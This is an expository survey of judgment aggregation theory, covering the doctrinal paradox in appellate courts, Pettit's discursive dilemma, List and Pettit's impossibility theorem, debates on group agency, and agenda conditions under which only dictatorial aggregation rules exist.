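American appeal courts normally vote on the outcome, though they rarely discuss the choice. Rogers wants them to do so in every case. The main argument for this is that the court then does what most of its judges think it should do. Greenberg made this point in his Hanover dissent, observing that two out of three is a majority. Kornhauser and Sager gave this argument weight in the criminal appeal they discuss, where two judges thought the trial defective and it seemed unfair to keep the defendant in prison merely because they disagreed about what the defect was.

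The main objection to outcome voting is that the court's reasons may fail to support its decision. After Eastern Enterprises, a lower court knew that the Act was unconstitutional but could not point to a clause that a majority thought it violated. Post and Salop argued that outcome voting therefore gives lower courts no guidance and makes precedent incoherent. Ambro asked why judges should bother to publish their reasons if those reasons need not support the result.

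Kornhauser and Sager had a partial reply in 1986. They were answering Frank Easterbrook, a judge and legal scholar, who had used Arrow's theorem to argue that courts with several members are prone to inconsistency. They imagined three judges with three different theories of free speech and asked how they would vote on three laws:

| | Ban on misleading advertisements | Ban on leaflets in public places | Ban on corporate campaigning in referendums |
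|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | uphold | uphold | strike down |
| Judge B | strike down | strike down | strike down |
| Judge C | uphold | strike down | uphold |
| Majority | uphold | strike down | strike down |

No two judges share a theory, but the same judges would decide any of these cases the same way if it came up again. Arrow's theorem concerns groups that have to rank all the options, but a court only has to pick one.

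This shows that the court would not contradict itself, which is all that Kornhauser and Sager meant by consistency. They distinguished it from coherence, which requires the decisions to follow from a unified set of principles. The majority's row in the table need not meet that requirement, even if each judge's row does. Lower courts mostly face new cases, for which they need principles, so the reply answers Easterbrook's argument better than Post and Salop's.

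### Voting on the issues

Post and Salop proposed that appeal courts should vote on each issue and let those votes determine the outcome. The court's reasons then always support its decision. But a judge may have to vote for a result he or she thinks is wrong, as Ambro did, and may also have to answer a question that should not arise. In one of Nash's examples, a judge believes that a trial court was right to admit a confession, but under issue voting may still have to say whether admitting it did any harm, assuming it was a mistake. Ambro answered that a judge on a panel is not acting alone and should accept the panel's finding on each issue before going on to the next.

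A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as an issue. Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways (1981) concerned an Iowa law that limited the length of trucks. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the law unconstitutionally interfered with interstate commerce. Cohen splits this question into two. The justices thought, five to four, that courts should defer to the state's assessment of road safety and, seven to two, that the state could rely on safety evidence it had first produced at trial. Anyone who accepted both points would have upheld the law, as the three dissenters did. Issue voting would therefore have struck down the law if the Court had treated the case as one issue, and upheld it if the Court had treated it as two. Critics such as Rogers and Stearns warn that judges could exploit this by dividing a case to get the result they want.

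Ambro suggested limiting issue voting to arguments that could each have been a separate appeal if the law allowed appeals on single points before the end of a case. That would rule out some artificial divisions, but it would not settle what to do about precedents. A defender of issue voting could ask the justices in Hein to vote separately on whether to keep the precedent. Cohen replies that every precedent rests on earlier ones, so the justices might have to keep voting until they had reopened a whole area of law.

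### Voting on how to vote

Kornhauser and Sager reject both uniform rules because they think the importance of agreed reasons depends on the decision. Their 2004 article illustrates this with three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, which Patricia thinks is better at the bistro and Lisa at the rib restaurant. Jane also thinks the rib restaurant has better food, but she prefers the bistro because it is closer. In a vote on the outcome, the bistro wins two to one. If the friends voted on the issues, they would agree two to one that food matters more than distance, and two to one that the rib restaurant has better food, so they would go there. It would be bizarre to overrule Jane like this, since the friends are only combining preferences. Judges make claims about what the law requires, so their reasons matter more.

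Kornhauser and Sager proposed in 1993 that judges who notice a clash between the two methods should discuss it openly and then take a "metavote" on which one to use. They said the judges should consider whether the outcome or the reasons matter more in the case, whether the issues are independent of each other, how serious the consequences are, and how the choice affects relations with other courts and how their own court runs.

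Nash agrees that no single method suits every case but criticises the metavote. He argues that it treats some areas of law differently without good reason, and that its criteria are loose enough to create new disagreements that it cannot resolve. He would replace these criteria with sharper rules that apply to all subjects and add a procedure for disputes about the method. Still, a metavote would at least commit the whole panel to one method. Judges already choose between the methods, usually without saying so, and Nash himself reports that judges have used different methods in the same case.

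Another problem is that the judges know what result each method will produce. In the contract case, judges A and B want the defendant to win, and they can ensure it by choosing outcome voting. The majority on the outcome can do the same in every paradoxical case, so a metavote gives the same result as outcome voting unless some judges choose the method on principle. Kornhauser and Sager set strategic voting aside in 1986 because they considered it inconsistent with the idea that judges look for the right answer. Ambro did choose on principle, favoring issue voting even though it led to the result he had opposed. Fuentes supported him on the method, and Post suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy that the panel had in effect adopted issue voting by two votes to one.

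## The first impossibility theorem and the case for consistent groups, 2001 to 2011

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the doctrinal paradox is one case of a problem for any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons. The problem can arise in a workforce or a political party, even though neither has a legal doctrine to tell it which issues to vote on. Pettit called it "discursive" because it requires only that people discuss their reasons and decide together. He called it a "dilemma" because the group has to choose between two options that both have drawbacks, which he did not consider strictly paradoxical.

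### The discursive dilemma

Pettit's main example is a firm owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. In the version List and Pettit used a year later, the workers agree to do this if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
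|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three workers want to keep the pay rise, but each reason for giving it up has majority support. If a chairperson takes a show of hands on each reason and applies the agreed rule, the firm gives up the pay rise, whereas the workers keep it if they vote only on the pay rise itself.

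A group can leave it to each member to be consistent and adopt the majority view on every question. Pettit calls this "individualising" reason. Or the group can require its own judgments to be consistent, which he calls "collectivising" reason, and sometimes overrule a majority to achieve it. One way to collectivise reason is to vote on the reasons and deduce the decision from them. The workers could instead keep the pay rise and reverse one of their earlier findings, for example by concluding that the guard would not work after all.

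This flexibility helps Pettit answer Kornhauser and Sager's example of a criminal appeal, in which most of the judges want to overturn the conviction but a majority rejects each ground for doing so. He replies that a court can collectivise reason and still order a retrial. The judges might treat the majority for a retrial as a reason to revise a vote on one of the grounds, or adopt a rule that a ground fails only if all of them reject it.

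List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives a historical example that he takes from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789, the French Constituent Assembly debated whether the new legislature should have one chamber or two. It contained three blocs of roughly equal size:

| | Is it desirable to stabilise the regime? | Would two chambers stabilise it? | Should there be two chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|
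| Reactionaries | no | yes | no |
| Moderates | yes | yes | yes |
| Radicals | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The Assembly voted only on the last question, and the proposal for two chambers lost. Elster thinks it might have won if the members had voted on the other two questions instead and had voted honestly, but he acknowledges that these are big ifs. List's assumption that two chambers are desirable exactly when both of the other answers are yes is not quite right, because someone who wanted an unstable regime and expected two chambers to produce one would also have supported them. But no bloc held that combination of views, and the majority's three answers still conflict when the assumption is corrected to allow for it.

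### Mongin's distinction

Mongin argues that List and Pettit changed the problem as well as its name. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict. In List and Pettit's formal version, the discursive dilemma is a contradiction among the results of majority votes on all the propositions, with no need to separate premises from conclusion. Mongin does not think Pettit's move beyond the courtroom can be the difference, since anyone could see that the paradox arises outside courts.

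The contract case shows what changed. Write v for "the contract was valid", b for "the defendant breached it" and d for "the defendant owes damages". The legal doctrine is then d ↔ (v ∧ b), where ↔ means "if and only if". In a companion paper of 2004, List and Pettit gave the doctrine a column of its own:

| | v | b | d ↔ (v ∧ b) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | yes | no |
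| Judge C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ordinary propositional logic is enough to show that the four majority judgments contradict each other. Mongin grants that treating the problem as a logical contradiction was fruitful, because it let researchers study every set of connected propositions with the same tools. But the change came in stages, and in 2001 Pettit still illustrated the dilemma by the clash between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion.

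Mongin also thinks that the new version lost the distinction between the issues and the case, which gives a legal decision its structure. In the new version, judges vote on the doctrine as one more proposition, under the same voting rule as the facts. But a doctrine may be a rule or a command rather than a proposition. It would then be neither true nor false, so it would have no place on an agenda. Kornhauser and Sager have never fully explained their doubts about the formal theory, and Mongin suggests that objections like these may be the reason for them.

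Voting on the doctrine is harmless in the contract case, where all three judges accept it, but it matters when judges disagree about the law. List and Pettit's version fits some legal practice, since courts do sometimes vote on the law. The justices in effect did so in Hein when they divided over whether to keep the precedent. But to represent a court whose members take the doctrine as fixed and decide only how to apply it, the version would have to remove the doctrine from the agenda and make it a constraint on the answers.

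### List and Pettit's theorem

The contradictions so far all come from majority voting. List and Pettit asked whether some other rule would avoid them. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose agenda includes two simple propositions p and q, their conjunction p ∧ q, and the negations of all three. No aggregation rule for such a group satisfies all of universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity.

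The proof assumes that a rule meets all four conditions and derives a contradiction.

1. Only the number of supporters matters. Suppose r and s have equally many supporters in some profile. Redistribute the judgment sets among the members so that the people who now accept s are exactly those who accepted r before. By anonymity, the group's judgment on s stays the same. By systematicity, the group now treats s as it treated r before, because the same people support it. So in the original profile the group accepts both r and s, or neither.
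2. The rule fails if the number of members, n, is even. Let half of them accept p and the other half ¬p. These propositions have equally many supporters, so the group accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.
3. The rule also fails if n is odd. Then there are at least three members, and they can hold these views:

| Number of members | p | q | p ∧ q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
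| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Supporters** | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

Here p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) have equally many supporters, so the group accepts all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept ¬p, ¬q and p ∧ q to satisfy completeness, and these three are also inconsistent.

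With three members, this is the same case as the hiring committee. With seven, p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) each have four supporters. Majority voting accepts all three, which is inconsistent. A two-thirds rule requires five votes, so it accepts nothing and leaves every question open. A perverse rule that always sides with the minority accepts ¬p, ¬q and p ∧ q, which is also inconsistent.

List and Pettit point out that ties cannot occur in step 3, so the theorem is not really about ties, although step 2 may give that impression. The impossibility also does not depend on members holding inconsistent or incomplete opinions, since everyone in the proof is consistent and complete. Requiring a rule to accept such opinions as well would only add to the profiles it must handle.

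The theorem resembles Arrow's, but in their 2004 paper List and Pettit conclude that neither follows straightforwardly from the other. Theirs is hard to derive from Arrow's because Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine complete rankings. If every possible judgment set were treated as a candidate in an election, a member's judgments would reveal only that member's favourite candidate. Translating rankings into judgments is easier, as Condorcet's treatment of rankings had shown.

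### How much the theorem rules out

In 2006, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved that List and Pettit's theorem still holds when anonymity is weakened to non-dictatorship. Mongin presents their result as the improved version of the theorem. On the same agenda, every systematic rule that satisfies universal domain and collective rationality is a dictatorship, so giving some members more votes than others does not avoid the impossibility.

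Guilbaud's idea of winning coalitions yields a short proof. Under systematicity, whether a coalition wins does not depend on the proposition.

- Of any coalition and its complement, exactly one wins. If one of them accepts p and the other ¬p, the group has to accept exactly one of these propositions.
- If U and V win, their overlap wins. Let exactly U accept p and exactly V accept q. The group accepts both, so it must also accept p ∧ q, which only the members of the overlap accept.
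- If U wins, so does any coalition D that contains it. Let exactly D accept p and exactly U accept q. Then exactly U accepts p ∧ q, so the group accepts it and must accept p as well.

The last step of Guilbaud's proof used these properties to show that a single member decides everything, and here one conjunction is enough to establish them.

Both theorems depend heavily on systematicity, which List and Pettit call "undeniably a demanding condition". A simple veto rule shows how demanding it is. Suppose the hiring committee accepts each of p, q and p ∧ q only if all its members do, and otherwise accepts the negation. All members accept p ∧ q exactly when all of them accept p and all of them accept q, so the committee never contradicts itself. It also reaches a judgment on every proposition, treats all members alike and decides each proposition separately. The rule meets every condition in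 List and Pettit's theorem except systematicity, which it violates only because p needs everyone's support and ¬p needs just one supporter. Few committees would want this rule, since it would reject a candidate's teaching and research even if two of three members rated each highly.

List and Pettit asked in a footnote whether their result would still hold if a rule had to treat two propositions alike only when they have the same logical form. The veto rule is a counterexample on the smallest agenda the theorem covers. It treats p like q and ¬p like ¬q, and the weaker condition does not require it to treat p like ¬p.

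Mongin concludes that the discursive dilemma is really a "trilemma". List and Pettit had described a conflict between responsiveness to members and collective rationality, but the theorem adds systematicity as a third element. The theorem also does not cover agendas that lack the required conjunction. Later theorems addressed both limits by replacing systematicity with independence and specifying which agendas lead to impossibility.

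### Why a group might have to be consistent

List and Pettit did not conclude that groups are doomed to contradict themselves. They concluded that a group can avoid it only by giving up one of the conditions. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that groups with a lasting purpose will usually put collective consistency ahead of responsiveness to their members. His argument runs as follows:

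1. People who pursue a purpose together must make joint judgments about their opportunities and the best means to their ends.
2. They usually have to discuss these judgments, so the group builds up a record.
3. Sooner or later, the record implies an answer to some new question, and a majority may vote for a different answer.
4. A group that tolerates such conflicts will be ineffective, because actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all serve the same purpose. It will also lose the loyalty of its members and the respect of outsiders.
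5. The group therefore has to collectivise reason.
6. It cannot always do so by abandoning its earlier judgments, because nobody would take such a fickle group seriously. Its past judgments must often serve as premises for new ones.

For example, the members of a political party that rules out borrowing might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they would have to decide whether to spend more on other things.

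| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no, spend less |
| Member B | no | no, spend less | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The majority's budget is unworkable even though each member's own budget is workable. The party can keep to its earlier decisions and refuse the extra spending in September, or it can break its promise on taxes. Pettit expects it usually to keep to its earlier decisions, because it would otherwise become "a laughing-stock".

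The example extends the discursive dilemma to groups whose members never discuss a shared list of premises. A and B can oppose higher taxes for different reasons, and their vote still limits what the party can consistently do later. Mongin thinks Kornhauser and Sager were originally interested in this kind of consistency over time too, and turned to single cases because those were easier to analyse.

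Step 4 is the most doubtful. Pettit admits that a group may occasionally live with an inconsistency, openly or in secret, so his argument shows only that groups face pressure to be consistent. Following the record also makes a group's position depend on the order of its votes, a problem he does not discuss at length. If the party had voted on both kinds of spending before it voted on taxes, the same three members with the same opinions would have committed it to raising taxes.

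Pettit's 2001 article adds a reason for groups to be consistent that does not depend on effectiveness. People can challenge a government or an employer only if it answers to the reasons it gives, and a group that lets each majority stand may not do so. He compares such a group to a man with three selves who is thinking of buying a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. His ecological self wants no car but considers a Volvo the best one to have, and his social self wants a car and thinks it should be a Volvo. If the selves settle each question by majority vote, he does not buy the Volvo, although he will tell anyone who asks that he wants a car and that a Volvo is the best choice. He is not "conversable", in Pettit's word, so there is no point in arguing with him.

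### From consistent groups to group agents

Pettit then argues that a group that collectivises reason has a mind of its own. He defines an agent as a system that forms beliefs and intentions, acts on them and revises them in a broadly rational way. A well-organised party or firm does all this within the limits of its purpose, so he counts it as an agent. He concedes that it has no senses or memory of its own and no degrees of belief. Such groups are persons, he writes, but "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

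The British philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that talk of a group's beliefs only summarises the beliefs of its members. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. Pettit's firm is a counterexample if its workers vote on the reasons, because the firm then judges that it should give up the pay rise, though none of its workers thinks so. Pettit also uses this case to answer the complaint that he counts the same people twice, once as workers and once as the firm. He replies that the firm can hold a view that all its workers reject, even though it cannot exist without them.

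In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes fix a group's judgments, but argue that the group's judgment on one proposition generally depends on the members' judgments on many. Suppose the three workers all come to think that the danger is trivial and change their minds about nothing else. They all still oppose the sacrifice, but if the firm decides by a vote on the reasons, it switches from supporting the sacrifice to opposing it.

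The 2002 theorem does not by itself show that rational groups must work like this. A group that settles each proposition by the votes on that proposition satisfies independence, but it need not satisfy systematicity. The veto rule and dictatorship both work proposition by proposition, and both are consistent on the theorem's agenda. List and Pettit's claim therefore depends on the later theorems based on independence, and it holds only for groups that face sufficiently complex agendas and have no dictator.

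In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) developed the position into a general theory. They argue that group agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them, and that law, morality, politics and the social sciences must take account of this. Commercial firms qualify as group agents, but markets don't. Pettit makes a similar contrast between a party and the general public. If a poll finds majorities for lower taxes and for higher spending of every kind, nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word, because the public has no procedure for keeping its views consistent.

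### Objections to group minds

Consistent judgments alone do not show that a group has a mind. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, considers two premises that might complete the argument. The first is that the best explanations of social life require group minds. Roth thinks this is weak, because there are rival explanations in terms of individuals and Pettit never says which social theory he has in mind. The second is the practical premise that people who want to achieve a shared purpose have to impose consistency on the group. This fits Pettit's examples better, but Roth replies that Pettit then has to explain why it is rational for each individual to take part. The workers in the firm, for example, have to carry out a decision that every one of them considers a mistake. Pettit says that individuals always decide whether to act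 for the group or for themselves, but that does not explain why anyone in this position should choose the group.

Another objection is that groups issue statements without believing them. In *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) distinguish what a research team reports from what it believes, if it believes anything. A high-energy physics paper can have thousands of authors, none of whom can check every claim in it. Bright, Dang and Heesen argue that coauthors therefore need not all endorse everything they publish, and they note that at least two of the three support each statement in their own article.

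If that is right, a consistent document is poor evidence of a group mind. The aggregation problem remains, though, since Bright and colleagues also want the published claims to be consistent. Pettit's argument is stronger for groups that have to act on what they have said, such as a party that must write a budget after winning an election, than for a team of coauthors, who can disband once their paper is out.

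According to Bright and colleagues, the philosopher K. Brad Wray holds that groups merely "accept" claims and do not believe them, because beliefs are involuntary and stable, whereas groups adopt views to suit their practical goals and readily drop them. Pettit's argument from the group's record answers only the point about stability, because a group with a lasting purpose cannot freely change its mind. The group's view is still a matter of choice, since the members choose the procedure that produces it. The dispute does not affect the theorem, because List and Pettit define a judgment as an act of assent, which covers accepted claims as well as beliefs.

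The philosopher Carol Rovane agrees that groups can be agents but thinks List and Pettit underestimate what this involves. In her view, when people achieve rationality together, the group's will is not a function of its members' separate opinions. She therefore sees a serious tension between List and Pettit's realism about group agents and their individualism, in which each member remains an agent in their own right and the group's judgments are built from the members' votes. Pettit expresses this individualism clearly when he insists that the individual always has the final say.

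The argument for group minds relies on cases in which the group's judgment departs from its members' own. A more damaging objection to it, which Lars Moen argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), is that members can vote strategically to control the result. In the firm, worker A can do this alone by falsely denying that the danger is serious. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the firm keeps the pay rise, as all three workers wanted. An observer who treated the firm as an agent would conclude that it had changed its mind about electrocution, and would miss the false vote. Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) explores the alternative that group agency is only a fiction.

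How much this undermines List and Pettit depends on how people vote. If members misreport their views to get the outcome they want, the gap between the group's judgment and theirs closes, which removes the best evidence that the group has a separate mind. But some people vote sincerely even when that means losing the outcome they want, as Judge Ambro did in the Hanover case.

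## Which sets of questions rule out consistent issue-by-issue voting, 2005 to 2026

Around 2005, several researchers reversed List and Pettit's problem by fixing a more plausible list of conditions on the rule and asking which agendas allow any rule that meets them. The conditions were universal domain, collective rationality, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, which are Arrow's conditions applied to judgments in general. Wilson and then Rubinstein and Fishburn had already found agendas on which no rule meets all of these conditions. Dokow and Holzman point out that those earlier tests were sufficient but not necessary, so an agenda could fail them and still allow only dictatorial rules, whereas the new tests classify every finite agenda correctly.

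### Winning coalitions for each proposition

The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe began this work in 2002, in a manuscript on voting procedures that give nobody a reason to lie. *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe 2010) describes a rule by its winning coalitions. A coalition is winning for a proposition r if the group accepts r whenever exactly the members of that coalition accept r. Guilbaud used one list of winning coalitions for all questions, but independence allows a separate list for each proposition.

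Under majority voting, the hiring committee accepts any proposition that at least two of its three members accept. Under the veto rule, it accepts p, q or p ∧ q only if all three members do, while one member is enough for it to accept ¬p, ¬q or ¬(p ∧ q).

The group has to accept exactly one of r and ¬r, so a coalition wins for r exactly when the remaining members do not win for ¬r. Nehring and Puppe also require monotonicity, which means that a winning coalition still wins when new members join. Neither requirement guarantees consistency. For that, the rule needs the intersection property:

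*Take any minimally inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda, and for each proposition in it choose a coalition that wins for that proposition. The chosen coalitions always have a member in common.*

A rule with this property never produces a contradiction. If it did, the contradictory result would contain a minimally inconsistent set. The supporters of each proposition in that set would form a winning coalition, and some member would belong to all of them. That member would accept the whole inconsistent set, which universal domain does not allow.

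Conversely, a rule without the property can produce inconsistent group opinions. Suppose the chosen coalitions have no common member, so each member of the group is missing from at least one. Let each member reject one proposition whose coalition excludes them and accept the rest of the set. Each member's opinions are consistent, because removing any proposition from a minimally inconsistent set makes it consistent. Everyone in a proposition's coalition then accepts it, and others may too, so the group accepts the entire inconsistent set.

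On the agenda p, q, p ∧ q, the minimally inconsistent sets are {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, {¬p, p ∧ q}, {¬q, p ∧ q} and each proposition paired with its negation. The committee's contradiction came from the majorities {1, 2} for p, {1, 3} for q and {2, 3} for ¬(p ∧ q). No member belongs to all three, so majority voting lacks the property. Applying the recipe in the last paragraph to these majorities reproduces the hiring committee's votes. Member 1 is missing from the third majority and so accepts p ∧ q, member 2 is missing from the second and so rejects q, and member 3 is missing from the first and so rejects p.

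The property also shows what else the committee could do. Suppose a group of n members accepts p with at least a votes, q with at least b and p ∧ q with at least c. Then ¬(p ∧ q) needs n + 1 − c votes, and similarly for ¬p and ¬q. Coalitions of given sizes are certain to share a member exactly when the numbers of people they leave out add up to less than n. The three nontrivial sets therefore require

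(n − a) + (n − b) + (c − 1) < n,
(a − 1) + (n − c) < n,
(b − 1) + (n − c) < n.

The last two lines mean that a and b are at most c, and the first means that a + b is at least n + c. Together they force a = b = c = n, so the veto rule is the only monotonic rule that treats all members alike and settles this agenda issue by issue.

### When majority voting is safe

An agenda has the median property if every minimally inconsistent set on it has exactly two members. Majority voting by an odd number of people is consistent on every such agenda. If the majority's judgments were inconsistent, they would include two propositions that cannot both be true. The majorities behind those propositions would overlap, so at least one person would have to accept both, as in Guilbaud's argument for two questions.

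The median property is also necessary. If a minimally inconsistent set has three or more members, a group can split into three blocs, each less than half the group, with each bloc rejecting a different proposition from the set and accepting the rest. Every proposition in the set then has majority support, so the majority judgments are inconsistent.

Suppose a council votes on whether its budget should be at least 10 million, at least 20 million and at least 30 million. Any inconsistency must involve two conflicting answers, such as "at least 20" and "not at least 10". Majority voting therefore gives consistent results, and the outcome is the middle voter's position.

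Agendas without the median property may still allow consistent voting with a threshold other than a majority. For example, suppose a jury of nine must give a prize to at least one of three finalists. The three rejections form a minimally inconsistent set, so majority voting can leave the jury with no winner. But if three votes are enough for a prize, somebody always wins. Each juror votes for at least one finalist, so there are at least nine votes, and there could be at most six if no finalist received three.

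### Chains of entailment

To find out whether an agenda allows any acceptable rule, one has to look at how its propositions depend on each other. A proposition r conditionally entails s if some minimally inconsistent set contains both r and ¬s, leaving aside the trivial case in which r is itself ¬s. In other words, r implies s with the help of the other propositions in the set. Dokow and Holzman list ten such links for the hiring committee's agenda:

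| From | With the help of | To |
|---|---|---|
| p | q | p ∧ q |
| p | ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬q |
| q | p | p ∧ q |
| q | ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬p |
| ¬(p ∧ q) | p | ¬q |
| ¬(p ∧ q) | q | ¬p |
| ¬p | nothing | ¬(p ∧ q) |
| ¬q | nothing | ¬(p ∧ q) |
| p ∧ q | nothing | p |
| p ∧ q | nothing | q |

An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of these links leads from every proposition to every other, including its own negation. The committee's agenda is not totally blocked, because no link leads from a negated proposition to one without a negation. A chain from ¬p can reach ¬(p ∧ q) and ¬q, but never q. The agenda becomes totally blocked if the committee also votes on p ∨ q, since ¬p and p ∨ q together imply q.

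Another condition is the even-number-negation property, which an agenda has if it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. (Some definitions allow any even number, but this makes no difference.) The committee's agenda has this property because negating p and q in {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} gives the consistent set {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, the opinion of someone who thinks the candidate neither teaches well nor does good research.

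The agenda p, q, p ↔ q lacks this property. Reversing any two members of the inconsistent set {p, q, ¬(p ↔ q)} produces another inconsistent set, such as {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p ↔ q)}. Dokow and Holzman express the same condition using strings of 0s and 1s. An agenda lacks the property exactly when its feasible strings are affine, meaning that each constraint on them only fixes whether some group of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They prove that the feasible strings are affine exactly when "not" and "if and only if" are enough to express all the connections between the propositions. Such agendas are rare. Of the 65,535 nonempty sets of four-digit strings, only 307 are affine.

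### The dictatorship theorem

Dokow and Holzman proved that, in a group of three or more, if the agenda is totally blocked and has the even-number-negation property, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, unanimity and independence. They also proved that if the agenda lacks either property, some other rule satisfies all four conditions for such a group. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved the first result in the language of logic.

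| Agenda | Totally blocked? | Even-number negation? | Only dictatorships? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of at least 10, 20, 30 million | no | yes | no |
| p, q, p ∧ q | no | yes | no |
| p, q, p ↔ q | yes | no | no |
| p, q, p ∧ q, p ∨ q | yes | yes | yes |

The proof of the first half shows how control over one proposition spreads to all the others.

1. Winning spreads along the links. Let r conditionally entail s with the help of the propositions in Y, and let coalition C win for r. Suppose the members of C accept r, s and everything in Y, while everyone else accepts ¬r, ¬s and everything in Y. The group accepts Y by unanimity and r because C wins for it, so it must accept s. Only the members of C accept s, so C wins for s too.
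2. On a totally blocked agenda, the same coalitions therefore win for every proposition. Independence has turned into systematicity. It also follows that exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins.
3. Some minimally inconsistent set has at least three members. If all of them were pairs, every link would be an outright implication, and a chain from r to ¬r would make r a contradiction.
4. If a winning coalition U splits into S and T, one of the parts wins. Suppose neither does. Then everybody outside S wins, and so does everybody outside T. Take three propositions from the set in step 3. Let S reject only the first, T only the second, and the people outside U only the third. Each proposition in the set then has enough support, so the group contradicts itself.
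5. One member, d, wins alone. To find this person, split the whole group and then keep splitting whichever part wins.
6. Extra supporters never turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Suppose S wins but a larger coalition T does not, so that everybody outside T wins. Take a minimally inconsistent set in which reversing r and s together restores consistency. Let S reject only s, let the people outside T reject only r, and let the remaining members reject both. Exactly S accepts r and exactly the people outside T accept s, so the group accepts both, along with the rest of the inconsistent set.
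7. Every coalition that contains d therefore wins, and no other coalition does. The group always agrees with d.

Only step 6 uses the even-number-negation property. If we require monotonicity, step 6 is unnecessary, and an agenda forces a dictatorship exactly when it is totally blocked. This is Nehring and Puppe's version of the theorem.

For the other half, suppose the agenda is not totally blocked. Its propositions can then be divided into two classes with no link from the first to the second. If r is in the first class and ¬r in the second, the group accepts r as soon as one member does, and ¬r only if all members do. If r and ¬r are both in the first class, member 1 decides between them, and if both are in the second, member 2 does. Dokow and Holzman show that this rule is always consistent. On the hiring committee's agenda, the first class contains the negated propositions and the second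 class the others, so this is the veto rule.

A rule can avoid dictatorship and still be very unequal. Suppose a prize jury is choosing among three novelists and a poet, and must honour at least one of them but no more than one novelist. This agenda is not totally blocked, because nothing follows from a decision to honour the poet. But Nehring and Puppe show that every monotonic rule on an agenda of this kind has a local dictator, a member who alone settles some of the questions. Here one juror decides about all three novelists, and the others have a say only about the poet.

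Nehring and Puppe therefore asked when a monotonic rule can treat all members alike in a group of any size. Such a rule exists exactly when no proposition has both a chain leading to its own negation and a chain leading back. On every such agenda, the group can use some version of the veto rule, in which it starts from a default opinion and departs from it on a question only if every member wants to. For some agendas, such as the hiring committee's, no better rule of this kind exists.

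### The parity rule

The agenda p, q, p ↔ q is totally blocked, yet it allows a rule without a dictator. This is the parity rule, which accepts a proposition when an odd number of members accept it. Rubinstein and Fishburn had already found this rule for "exactly one of p and q". The feasible strings for p, q, p ↔ q are 111, 100, 010 and 001, which all contain an odd number of 1s. In a group of odd size, the rule adds an odd number of these strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so the sum also contains an odd number of 1s and is feasible.

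Dokow and Holzman prove that, on totally blocked agendas that lack the even-number-negation property, every rule that meets the conditions applies the parity rule to a subgroup with an odd number of members. If the subgroup has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship.

The parity rule gives people a reason to lie. If one member of a group of three accepts p and another rejects it, the third can get p accepted only by voting against it. List and Puppe report a general result by Dietrich and List on this problem. If every profile of rational opinions is admissible, the independent and monotonic rules are exactly those under which nobody can bring the group's judgment on a proposition into line with their own by misreporting their opinions. This is a good reason to want independence, but it applies only to rules that are also monotonic. Nehring and Puppe find it hard to see how an independent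 rule without monotonicity could be of practical interest, so total blockedness is the condition that matters for real committees.

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The most famous agenda of this kind comes from rankings. A group votes on three propositions: a, "x is better than y"; b, "y is better than z"; and c, "z is better than x". If ties are excluded, ¬a means "y is better than x", and ¬b and ¬c reverse their comparisons in the same way. Apart from trivial pairs such as {a, ¬a}, the minimally inconsistent sets are the two cycles {a, b, c} and {¬a, ¬b, ¬c}.

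The first cycle gives a link from each of a, b and c to the negation of each of the others. For example, if x is better than y and z is better than x, then z is better than y, so a leads to ¬b with the help of c. The second cycle gives links in the opposite direction, such as from ¬b to c with the help of ¬a. The chain

a → ¬b → c → ¬a → b → ¬c → a

A chain of conditional entailments passes through all six propositions and returns to its start, so the agenda is totally blocked. The agenda also has the even-number-negation property, because negating a and b in the first cycle gives the consistent set {¬a, ¬b, c}, which is the ranking z, y, x. By the dictatorship theorem, every rule that meets the conditions is a dictatorship.

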